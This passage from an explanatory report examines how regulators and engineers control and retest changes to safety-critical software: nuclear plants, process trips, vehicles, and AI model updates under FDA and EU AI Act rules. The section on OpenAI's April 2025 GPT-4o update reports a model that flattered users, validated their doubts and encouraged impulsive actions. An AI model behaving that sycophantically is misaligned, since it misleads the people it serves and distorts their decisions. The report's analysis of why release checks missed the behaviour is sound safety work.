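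Flying Starliner without astronauts first limited the harm from its first flight. Ariane 5's first flight was also a demonstration, but it carried satellites, which made its failure much more expensive.

### Why caught flaws leave little trace

These cases are a poor guide to how often each method works, because governments set up inquiries after failures. If a test team finds a crossed wire before a plant opens, an electrician fixes it and usually nobody outside the project hears of it. Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to keep test records private. The problem that reviewers missed on Ariane 5 is famous, but Lions and colleagues wrote that reviews on a programme of that size deal successfully with "literally thousands of problems".

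Some faults found in tests do become public, mostly at plants already in service, where owners have to report certain faults to the regulator. One notice, NRC (1993), describes a routine test in December 1992 at Indian Point 3 in New York of the backup system that starts auxiliary water pumps if the main protection fails. It found that a required 40-second delay was in the wrong place in the software, so under some conditions the pumps would not have started automatically. A technician had introduced the error nearly six months earlier while reinstalling the program, and nobody had properly retested the program afterward.

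The same notice describes a fault that was found sooner, at FitzPatrick in 1991. After technicians replaced some faulty circuit cards in a temperature monitor, the plant declared the channel fit for service. A checkout test then showed that one module would discard any sensor reading more than 10% away from the average, instead of 100%. If one area had become much hotter than the rest, the module could have discarded the readings from that area.

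Even at operating plants, reporting can depend on the owner's judgement. Byron's owner notified the NRC of the design flaw in a "voluntary report".

A made-up example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose a project contains 1,000 design flaws. Reviewers find 900, testers find 90 of the remaining 100, and the last 10 cause failures in service. Each method has caught 90% of the flaws that reached it. Someone who reads only the accident inquiries will see ten flaws that both methods missed, and may conclude that neither is much use. If the 90 flaws found in testing are also made public but the 900 found in review are not, testing will appear to have caught 90 out of 100 and review none.

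Records from operating nuclear plants probably overrepresent faults found by testing installed equipment, because a failed test is more likely to produce a public report than a correction to a drawing. This is why Turkey Point is well documented. Inquiries are also biased, because investigators who already know the fault can nearly always name a simple test that would have revealed it. They seldom estimate how many other tests, equally plausible beforehand, the team would also have had to run.

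The HSE's study of 34 incidents, which traced 44% to specification and 6% to installation and commissioning, has the same limitation. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 29% to 61% for specification and 2% to 19% for installation and commissioning. No newer count on the same basis seems to have replaced the study in general use.

The sample also contains only faults that got past every check and then caused an incident. Engineers may make far more wiring mistakes than specification mistakes, but a site test finds most crossed wires, while a test written from a faulty specification will not detect the fault. The 44% is therefore better evidence that specification faults are hard to catch than that they are the most common kind.

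## How design-control rules apply to software changes

A test result is evidence about the equipment, program, settings and connected systems as they were on the day of the test. After a change, engineers can keep the result if they can show that the change does not affect anything the result depended on. Repainting a pump, for example, clearly does not invalidate its flow test. Software changes are harder to assess, because one edited line can alter a value that a function elsewhere in the program reads, or slow the cycle in which every other function runs.

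Most industries have rules for deciding how much of the old evidence still counts after a software change and who has to agree. If owners had to restart the count of failure-free tests after every edit, few would be able to correct anything, and known faults would stay in service.

### Appendix B: the same care as the original design

US nuclear plants follow 18 quality assurance criteria from 1970, known as Appendix B. Criterion III, on design control, requires someone other than the designer to check each design through a review, a separate calculation or a test programme. Design changes must have controls "commensurate with" those applied to the original design, and the organisation that produced the design must approve each change unless the owner appoints another. An owner therefore cannot use a lighter process for a software correction just because it is one line long.

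This rule is weak because it requires only as much care with a change as went into the original design. If the original reviewers shared a wrong assumption, reviewers who take the same care with the change will probably repeat it. When FPL's engineers revised the Turkey Point self-test program in 1992, they missed the latch error that the designer and verifier had missed before them.

Criterion III also requires a team that substitutes a test programme for other checks to test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. For a motor, those might be the highest temperature and the lowest voltage. For the Turkey Point sequencers, they included an injection signal that arrived at least 15 seconds into one of five self-test steps. Nobody could have picked that condition without first studying the logic, so a software team needs a good analysis before it can rely on testing instead.

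Criterion XI covers testing. Besides the written procedures and limits described earlier, it requires teams to confirm that prerequisites are met, use adequate instruments, test in suitable environmental conditions, and evaluate the results. It doesn't specify which tests to repeat after a change, but the NRC's 1996 letter partly filled that gap for safety logic.

### When a plant may make a change without asking

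A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, decides whether a plant's owner needs the NRC's approval before making a change. The starting point is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and the accidents it must withstand. The owner needs approval for any change to the technical specifications in the licence, and for any other change that would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident in the report happens, or in the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions
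- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- make possible an accident of a different type, or a malfunction with a different result, from any in the report
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding
- depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses in its safety analysis

The rule settles only who decides. A change that needs no approval must still satisfy Appendix B, and may still need months of testing.

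These questions are hard to apply to software because nobody can easily calculate how a new program changes the likelihood of a malfunction. NEI 96-07, the Nuclear Energy Institute's guide to the rule, therefore has a supplement for digital equipment, Appendix D, which the NRC endorsed in 2020 with clarifications. Appendix D lets owners make a qualitative assessment based on the features of the design, the quality of its development, and the operating record of similar equipment. Owners need not count a software failure as a new kind of malfunction if this assessment shows that it is much less likely than the failures in the safety report and about as likely as those the report leaves out, such as an undetected maintenance error.

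Under Appendix D, owners must also consider whether new equipment combines functions that used to be separate, since one fault could then disable them all, and whether new displays change how operators respond.

The assessment still depends heavily on judgement. Before November 1994, FPL could have cited a correct specification, an independent verifier and a factory test programme. The lack of other users would have counted against the sequencers, but an assessor might well have judged a shared software failure unlikely enough.

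The NRC is stricter about digital systems whose failure could defeat several layers of protection. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, its proposed rule from July 2026, explains that a common-cause failure could produce a malfunction with a different result from any in the safety report. In that case, the owner would need a licence amendment before making the change.

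### Impact analysis in process plants and vehicles

IEC 61508 focuses on how much development work the team must repeat after a software change, rather than on whether a regulator must approve the change. The team may begin a modification only with an authorised request that describes the change, the reason for it and the hazards it could affect. An impact analysis then determines which development step the team must return to. If the change affects a hazard, the team returns to the hazard analysis and repeats every later step. If it affects only the coding of one module, the team can start from that module's coding.

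The amount of retesting rises with the importance of the safety function. The standard highly recommends rechecking the changed module at all four safety levels, and rechecking other affected modules at all but the lowest. At the top two levels, it also highly recommends revalidating the complete system or running regression tests.

IEC 61511 has similar rules for process plants. Work may not start until the owner has analysed the effect on safety, completed a functional safety assessment and authorised the change. Replacing a part with an identical one is exempt, but a new version of a program seldom qualifies, even if the hardware looks the same.

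Carmakers have a further difficulty because they update vehicles they no longer own and cannot inspect. UN Regulation No. 156, which has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, therefore governs the manufacturer's update process as well as the vehicle. Before an update, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles will receive it, confirm that it is compatible with their last known configuration, and identify the systems that depend on the one it changes. The manufacturer must also assess whether the update affects anything authorities examined when approving the vehicle type and, if it does, go back to the approval authority.

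The regulation also requires the vehicle to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. This requirement does not protect against faulty software that installs successfully, so the manufacturer's own analysis and testing are still the main protection against a bad update.

All these rules work only if somebody traces the effects of a change correctly. An engineer who overlooks a dependency will classify the change as minor, and the rule will then allow a lighter check.

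### A one-line change to a trip

Suppose the chemical plant from the earlier example has replaced its voting relays with a programmable controller, repeated its thirteen test runs and got the same times. The feed pump makes the pressure swing 0.3 bar above and below its average twice a second. When the average is 19.8 bar, the peaks pass the 20-bar setpoint and trip the plant needlessly.

An engineer proposes to edit one line. At present, a channel trips as soon as its reading passes 20 bar. Under the change, the reading would have to stay above 20 bar for a full second. Before choosing the tests, the team searches the program for everything that uses the edited setting:

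| What depends on the line | Effect of the change | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure trip | Comes 1 second later | Repeats the timed runs, including full flow and a demand during a stroke test |
| High-temperature trip, which reads the same setting | Also comes 1 second later, though nobody wanted that | Gives it a separate setting, then tests both trips |
| Response to a broken sensor cable | The controller treats it as a high reading, so it also waits | Repeats run 10 |
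| Restart after a power failure | The one-second count begins again | Sends a demand during a restart |
| Sensor and valve | None, because the line runs only in the controller | Keeps the earlier times of 0.9 and 7.1 seconds |

The last row is an example of results that remain valid after an edit. The team can reuse the measured times of the sensor and the valve, but not the total time, because the edit cannot affect either component.

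A cautious manager might skip this analysis and order all thirteen runs again. The high-pressure trips would now take between 7.7 and 9.3 seconds. None would fail, because the failure limit is 9.9 seconds, but all would exceed the 7.5-second design budget and count as exceptions. The designers accepted an exception for the slow valve last time, so they might accept these too.

The change would still be dangerous. The test team raises the pressure with a hand pump or with nitrogen, and neither pulses. In service, each trough that falls below 20 bar restarts the one-second count. The troughs do not clear 20 bar until the average reaches 20.3, and at the worst-case rise of 0.2 bar per second that takes 1.5 seconds. The full delay is therefore up to 2.5 seconds. With full flow through the valve:

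- time before the change = 8.3 seconds
- time after the change = 8.3 + 1.5 + 1 = 10.8 seconds

The vessel passes its limit of 22 bar after 10 seconds. The pulsing that prompted the change would expose the problem, but no old test includes it. Averaging the reading over half a second, the length of one pulse, would remove the needless trips and add only about a quarter of a second of delay.

Automation makes it easy to repeat every test, and a team that can do so should, because this protects against dependencies that the search missed. But regression tests cover the conditions that mattered to the old design, so the team also has to identify any conditions that matter for the first time because of the change. Checking beyond the edited lines also helps. FPL found the third Turkey Point error while verifying its corrections to the first two.

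### The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where about 15 people went to hospital. Airbus identified a malfunction in one of the elevator aileron computers as a possible cause. These computers turn commands from the pilots and autopilot into movements of the control surfaces.

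On 28 November Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that the problem might affect about 6,000 aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to fit a safe version before carrying passengers again. The agency warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

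The vulnerable software version, L104, was an approved update. On most of the aircraft, technicians restored the previous version, which took a few hours. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus had fewer than 100 aircraft left to correct.

Airbus's announcement did not explain how the update had made the computer more vulnerable. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, doubted that the Sun was responsible, because its activity that day was unremarkable. He thought a cosmic ray from further away was more likely. The source makes little difference to testing, because particles that alter a value in memory arrive rarely and at random. A new software version can therefore pass every functional test, and then fly for a long time, without encountering one.

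Resistance to corrupted data is also easy to lose in an update, because it may not belong to any single function. A regression test that checks whether the elevator moves correctly on command will pass despite this loss if the computer's memory is not corrupted. To detect the loss, testers would have to deliberately corrupt values at many points in both versions of the program and compare the results. An impact analysis would lead to that test only if someone had listed the old version's error tolerance as something to preserve.

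The recovery went well because a sound earlier version existed and was still compatible with the rest of the aircraft. The A320 case therefore supports keeping the previous version ready, although the need for it became clear only after an incident in which people were injured.

### The NRC's proposal of July 2026

On 1 July 2026, in response to a presidential order of May 2025, the NRC proposed a revision of its reactor rules that it called the most comprehensive modernisation of reactor licensing in decades (NRC, 2026). Several of the proposal's 17 provisions affect design changes, including one that would set thresholds for changing a certified reactor design during construction and operation. The two most relevant to software would loosen 10 CFR 50.59 and create an alternative to Appendix B.

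NRC staff expected to publish the final rule on 29 December 2026, with effect 30 days later, according to the agency's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), the transcript of a meeting with its independent safety advisers. On that schedule, the existing rules still apply in early December.

Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh, who argues that the agency's regulations have not kept pace with new technologies and energy needs. The NRC estimates that the full package of 17 provisions would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or $802 million if future savings are discounted at 7% a year. Most of the provisions are unrelated to software, so these figures are a poor guide to the value of the changes below.

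### Risk figures in decisions about changes

When the NRC last rewrote 10 CFR 50.59, in 1999, it did not let owners use risk calculations to show that a change would cause only a minimal increase in risk. The staff now consider the calculations mature enough. Under a new paragraph, an owner could use them for the two criteria that limit increases in accident frequency and in the likelihood that safety equipment will malfunction. The change would also have to maintain safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection.

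The limits are in draft guidance, which the staff presented at the NRC meeting:

| Measure, per year | Largest increase from one change | Limit for the plant after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 0.5 in a million | 100 in a million |
| Large early release of radioactive material | 0.05 in a million | 10 in a million |

The owner's risk model would have to cover all relevant hazards, including external ones such as earthquakes, unless the owner justified leaving any out. The NRC would need to have accepted the model in an earlier application. The owner could not use the model's results while any relevant finding from a review of the model remained open.

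FPL estimated that the latch error at Turkey Point added 2.1 in a million per year to the risk of core damage, about four times the proposed limit. It estimated that the breaker error added about 0.01 in a million, a fiftieth of the limit, but acknowledged that this error alone could have prevented a safety function. If an owner knowingly proposed a change with the same effect as the breaker error, only the requirements on margins and defence in depth, or one of the other criteria, could stop it.

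Nobody knew about either error when FPL installed the sequencers. A calculation then would have shown an increase only if it included an allowance for unknown software faults, and engineers have no reliable way to set that allowance.

Small increases can also add up. Turkey Point's baseline was 66.3 in a million, so an owner starting there could make 67 changes, each just under the single-change limit, before reaching the plant limit.

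The advisory committee's draft letter supported the proposal in general but found very little guidance on how owners should judge margins and defence in depth. NRC staff now check those judgements when they review similar requests. The draft recommended that the staff audit the first changes that owners approve themselves. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected more broadly, telling the committee that public confidence depends on uniform standards with a fixed core and that the NRC was using risk models beyond what the technology can support.

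The NRC answers that the calculations would supplement the existing safety analysis without replacing it, and that they can reveal weaknesses the older methods miss. This argument is fair for pumps and valves, for which plants have decades of failure data, but weaker for a new software program.

The new option may do little for digital upgrades because it leaves the other six criteria in place. A shared software failure can still count as a malfunction with a different result, however small the calculated risk. The NRC has asked the public whether the proposal adequately covers plants that have switched to digital controls.

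### More freedom to change analysis methods

Owners currently need NRC approval to depart from an analysis method in the safety report, unless the new method gives conservative or essentially the same results, or the NRC has already approved it for that use. The agency argues that this requirement discourages owners from adopting more accurate models.

Under the proposal, an owner could ask the NRC to approve a programme for checking its models. Such a programme has three parts. Verification checks that the computer code solves its equations correctly, validation compares the results with measurements, and uncertainty quantification estimates how large the errors in those results could be. The owner could then change a method without further approval if the approved programme covered that method and the new version met the programme's criteria. The checks would have to be stricter where a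 wrong answer could do more harm.

This matters for testing because acceptance limits come from analysis. In the chemical plant, the 10-second limit rests on a calculation that the pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar per second. If a new model put the rise at 0.15 bar per second, the limit would become 13.3 seconds, and the trip that failed a stroke test at 12.4 seconds would pass even though the equipment was no faster. The old limit was needlessly strict if the new model is right, but if the model is wrong, the team has lost its warning that the trip may be too slow.

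Kevin Heller, an NRC engineer, told the committee that the agency had already approved narrow versions of this arrangement. In a recent case, it considered letting a company refit a model to new data as long as the mathematical form stayed the same. The US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2023 on judging the credibility of models, and the aviation industry is developing a standard.

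Committee member Robert Martin warned that AI programming tools tend to work around a failed attempt instead of deleting it, which leaves unused branches that make the code hard to verify. Craig Harrington replied that the NRC could require a programme to deal with this before approving it. Scott Palmtag, another committee member, worried that many changes to a code would be too small to affect the calculated frequency of core damage and would go unnoticed. The staff answered that the programme does not depend on that figure.

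Supporters and advisers also disagree about who would benefit. The NRC expects the change to help new reactor designs especially, because their owners could improve the models as operating data came in. The committee's draft letter suggests that established manufacturers could benefit more easily, since validation needs test data and operating experience that new designs lack. Both could be right at different times, because owners of new designs have the most to gain from updating their models but can't validate them well until the reactors have run for a while.

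### Appendix T

The proposed Appendix T would be a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. The NRC acknowledges complaints that Appendix B has hardly changed since 1970, does not explicitly address software, and is unfamiliar to many suppliers outside the nuclear industry. Appendix T draws on ISO 19443, an international quality standard for nuclear suppliers. Owners would match the rigour of their checks to the importance of each item.

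The proposed text requires measures to verify that the design meets its requirements and to validate that equipment "as-built and as-operated" performs its intended function with its safety margin. Validating equipment as operated is a useful addition because, at Turkey Point, it would have meant testing the sequencers in automatic self-test.

Criterion 6 covers design changes. In its explanation, the agency gives reviews, inspections and unit tests as examples of verification, and integrated tests, analysis and simulations as examples of validation. This seems to let an applicant propose analysis or simulation where a supporter of whole-system testing would want to run the finished equipment. Criterion 8 covers inspection and acceptance tests for items and services the owner buys. The general rules on work include hold points and nonconformance reports.

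Appendix T, as proposed, would not be open to existing plants or to the first plant of a new design. An applicant would have to copy a plant that had already been built and operated, without changing the design, manufacture or operation of the items that Appendix T covers. Harrington asked whether a plant would have to return to Appendix B if someone later found a better way to make a component. Other members pointed out that suppliers might need two quality systems, one for the first plant and another for its copies. The NRC has asked for comments on widening eligibility.

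Walter Kirchner, another member, opposed extending the ISO approach to the first plants of a new design. In his view, Appendix B sets a standard for the product, while the ISO approach sets one for the process of managing quality. He thought a process standard might suit buying parts for a proven design but would weaken the checks on a new one.

The NRC suggests that it may not need to inspect suppliers for the later plants, because it would already have verified the design and the manufacturing methods. The staff softened this from an earlier draft, and could still inspect after a reported defect or an allegation. But relying on the first plant also has a risk, because every copy inherits any latent design flaw together with the first plant's record of successful tests. The IAEA advises giving identical reactors the same scope of commissioning tests, which would offer some protection because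 each new plant is another chance to find the flaw.

The committee's draft letter also describes a gap in the software rules, which cover digital equipment that performs a "safety function". Appendix T does not define that term. A narrow reading would exclude equipment kept for defence in depth, such as a diverse backup for the main protection system. The owner might then apply weaker software controls to the backup, which has to work when the main software fails.

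## How design-control rules apply to AI model updates

The team that edited the chemical plant's trip could search the program for everything that used the changed setting and retest only those parts. Nobody can do this with a retrained neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together. Each answer depends on a large share of the weights, so retraining a model to correct one kind of mistake can change its response to any input. An impact analysis would therefore have to list every function as affected.

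An overall test score can hide these changes. Suppose the old and new versions of a model each score 95% on a 10,000-question test. They may fail on the same 500 questions, or the new version may fail on 500 that the old one got right.

The EU's Joint Research Centre has looked for ways to measure how much a modified general-purpose model differs from the original, to help decide when it legally counts as a new model. One approach compares the two models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. The other uses figures about the modification process, which may be easier to obtain but can't show which answers changed.

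Many models' answers also vary randomly from run to run, which makes dangerous answers harder to catch. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 20 attempts on average, a single test run will miss it 95% of the time. Testers need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### What can change

The weights are only part of an AI system. Its owner can also change the training data, the prompt (standing instructions the model receives with each request), the documents the model can look up, the tools it can use and its permissions. The software that carries requests to the model and filters its answers also changes.

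Some of these changes look minor. Editing a prompt takes a minute and needs no training, so a company may treat it as a settings change, as CrowdStrike treated updates to its detection rules. Wider permissions don't change the model's answers, but they make a wrong answer more harmful. For example, if an AI system that could only suggest valve positions gains permission to set them, a wrong suggestion that an operator would have ignored will move the valve.

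Many device manufacturers also rent their model from a supplier. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the supplier may update the model after the device goes on sale. The manufacturer can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. It can also run the same test cases every day and investigate if the answers shift, although this reveals only changes that the cases cover.

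In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue that testing parts separately gives especially weak evidence about AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Failures often come from interactions between the planner, memory, tools and users, and an agent's behaviour can drift with updates and changing workflows. Of the 262 papers they classified, 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether evidence stays valid over time. These counts do not measure the quality of the research.

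### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that retrained its model every three months might need four submissions a year. Congress changed the law in December 2022 so that the FDA can authorise planned changes in advance, together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives current advice on how to write a plan for these changes.

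The plan begins with a description of the modifications. The FDA recommends that the description cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Typical examples are retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from a new make of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients who had little data before. The device must keep its intended use.

The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every device will receive the same changes. If each hospital's copy adapts to local patients, the copies come to differ, and test results from one hospital become weaker evidence of how the device performs at another. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers limit how much these updates can change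 the device.

The second part, the modification protocol, covers four subjects:

- data management, including how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep the test data separate from the training data
- retraining, including which parts of the model may change and what will trigger the work
- performance evaluation, with measures and acceptance limits set in advance
- update procedures, including how the manufacturer will install the change, inform users, monitor the results and, where applicable, return to an earlier version

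Where applicable, the FDA wants the manufacturer to verify and validate the entire device after each modification, not only the model. If the software drives hardware, the evaluation should include the effect on the hardware. The manufacturer must not implement a modification that fails to meet its limits. If the manufacturer finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan, it may run the tests again.

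The manufacturer should also compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. If the limit allows a loss of three percentage points in accuracy, a model that lost two points at each of five updates would pass every comparison with its predecessor but end up ten points worse. It would fail the comparison with the original at the second update, when its total loss reached four points.

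The third part is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer compares the device with and without each modification, weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the planned tests will keep the device safe. The manufacturer also considers how the modifications affect one another and their combined effect. Five optional modifications allow 2⁵ = 32 versions of the device, so approving each modification separately would leave most versions unexamined.

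A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

### A patient monitor inside and outside its plan

One of the FDA's examples is software for intensive care that analyses signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the model still detects nearly as many real episodes. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so the ones below are made up.

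The original model detects 90% of real episodes. The plan allows a loss of up to three points, so the new model must detect at least 87%, and the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above that limit. The retrained model halves the number of false alarms and detects 89% of episodes. Whether it passes depends on the size of the test:

| Test episodes | Detected | 95% confidence interval | Result |
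|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 356 (89%) | 85.9% to 92.1% | Fail |
| 2,000 | 1,780 (89%) | 87.6% to 90.4% | Pass |

With the larger test, the update falls within the plan, so the manufacturer records the change, revises the labelling, tells users and releases the new version without another submission.

The overall figure could still conceal a serious problem. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 episodes involved patients with pacemakers:

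| Patients | Episodes | Detected by the original | Detected by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pacemakers | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| All others | 1,900 | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,780 |

The new model passes even though it misses three times as many episodes in patients with pacemakers. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will identify changes in performance for particular groups of patients. Here the plan would need a separate limit for patients with pacemakers, and the manufacturer would include one only if it had thought of that group.

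In the FDA's example of an update outside the plan, the manufacturer retrains the same model, finds that it can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. Although the manufacturer followed the protocol when retraining, the new claim needs a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

A manufacturer also needs a new submission if it carries out a planned change in a way the plan doesn't cover. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The guidance includes a flowchart for these decisions, according to lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

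These plans suit a device with a narrow task and a measurable error rate. They are less suited to generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper sets no policy but raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the supplier's underlying model as well as their own.

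### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also lets companies plan changes in advance. Providers of high-risk AI systems must check them against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", even if the same organisation keeps using the system.

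Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, describes a substantial modification as a change that may affect a system's compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, or a change in the system's intended purpose. The Act's requirements include accuracy and robustness, and retraining may affect both. Read literally, the recital could therefore cover almost any unplanned retraining.

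Under Article 43 of the Act, changes to the performance of a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The definition of the term in Article 3 also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in that assessment, so planned changes can be exempt even when a company retrains its model by hand.

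The FDA asks for a protocol and acceptance limits for each modification, but Article 43 does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A provider might therefore be tempted to describe its future changes so broadly that nearly any change would fit.

The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the current dates:

| Type of system | Requirements apply from |
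|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure, recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is, or is a safety component of, a product under listed EU laws, such as a medical device or lift | 2 August 2028 |

The legal framework for conformity assessments has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* (2026), but the requirements it will enforce do not apply yet.

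Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. Owners therefore don't have to reassess equipment that works, but they also have a reason to avoid major changes, including ones that would make an old system safer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

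The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update had gone through four kinds of check:

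| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Did not block the release | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The measurements did not capture sycophancy in enough detail |
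| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users |

The company had rewarded the model partly for pleasing users, and the trial then measured whether users were pleased. The trial therefore had the same weakness as the training, since a more flattering model would do well in both. A safety monitor has the same problem if it reads the sensor it is supposed to check. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have made the company more confident in the same wrong answer.

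The expert testers were the only independent check that gave a warning. They had no measurement to counter the favourable ones, and nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday, it began returning to the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

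OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on expert judgement even when the measurements look good. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle changes. For some updates, it planned an optional early trial.

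The new tests should help with sycophancy. The commitment to act on expert judgement may also catch faults that nobody has written a test for, but it is harder to keep, since someone has to delay a release because of a feeling that may be wrong.

### Faults in serving an unchanged model

Users can also get worse answers from a model whose weights have not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software and hardware that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025.

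The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

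The second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August. It occasionally made the model produce very unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

The third was a flaw in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and then chooses among the most likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find these faster, and the flaw sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. Since December 2024, a workaround for a different problem had accidentally hidden the flaw. In late August, engineers corrected what they believed was the cause of the earlier problem and removed the workaround.

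The compiler fault was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were on. As with the Turkey Point latch, the system's state during the test affected the result.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Releasing changes to small groups first did not reveal the faults either. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms.

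A simple calculation shows how easily an evaluation can miss a fault like the first one. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of test questions correctly, but only 60% on the wrong server:

- with 0.8% of requests affected, the average falls by 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 points
- with 16% affected, it falls by 0.16 × 30 = 4.8 points
- the margin of error for 1,000 questions is about 1.9 points

The early fault would be indistinguishable from noise, and reducing the margin of error to 0.24 points would take about 60,000 questions. One request in 125 went to the wrong server, so comparing the intended and actual servers for about 370 requests would have given a 95% chance of catching at least one error. For faults in the surrounding software, direct checks like this are usually much more sensitive than tests of the model's answers.

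Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users. Continuous testing would be useful because the change of 29 August was not a model update, so a rule that required tests only before a new model would not have covered it.

### What to retest after each kind of change

The table shows which evidence each type of change puts in doubt. It assumes the owner has already tested the complete system once.

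| Change | Evidence it invalidates | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All results about the model's behaviour | Every behavioural test, compared case by case with the original and the last version, then the integrated tests |
| Training data | The same, plus the claim that the test cases are new to the model | A search for test cases in the training data, results for each group of users or operating conditions, then all the tests for new weights |
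| Prompt | Results about behaviour under the old instructions | Every behavioural test, then the integrated tests that depend on the model's answers |
| Documents the model can look up | Results for tasks that use them | Those tasks, including cases where a document is missing, outdated or deliberately misleading |
| Tools | Results for tasks that could involve the tool | Whole tasks from request to final action, including a tool that fails or responds late |
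| Permissions | The hazard analysis, and any test that relied on the old limits | The most dangerous action now possible, with the protection in place |
| Serving software or hardware | Evidence that the running system matches the tested one, and response times | The same cases through the live system on each type of hardware, with timing and routing checks |
| Filters, monitors and stop mechanisms | Results for the protection they provide | Demands that each one must detect, followed through to the final action |
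| Supplier's unannounced update | Possibly everything that depends on the model | All the tests for new weights, unless the supplier can show that the change was narrower |
| Intended purpose | The requirements and acceptance limits | Everything, starting with the hazard analysis |

Some evidence can remain valid even after the model's weights change. The warehouse truck's stopping test, for example, did not depend on how the AI chose its commands, so its result still holds after retraining unless the owner also widens the range of commands the AI can give.

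Separate protection therefore reduces the cost of updates as well as the risk. An owner without it must rely on the behavioural tests, which every retraining invalidates.

### The case for a full retest, and the cost of delay

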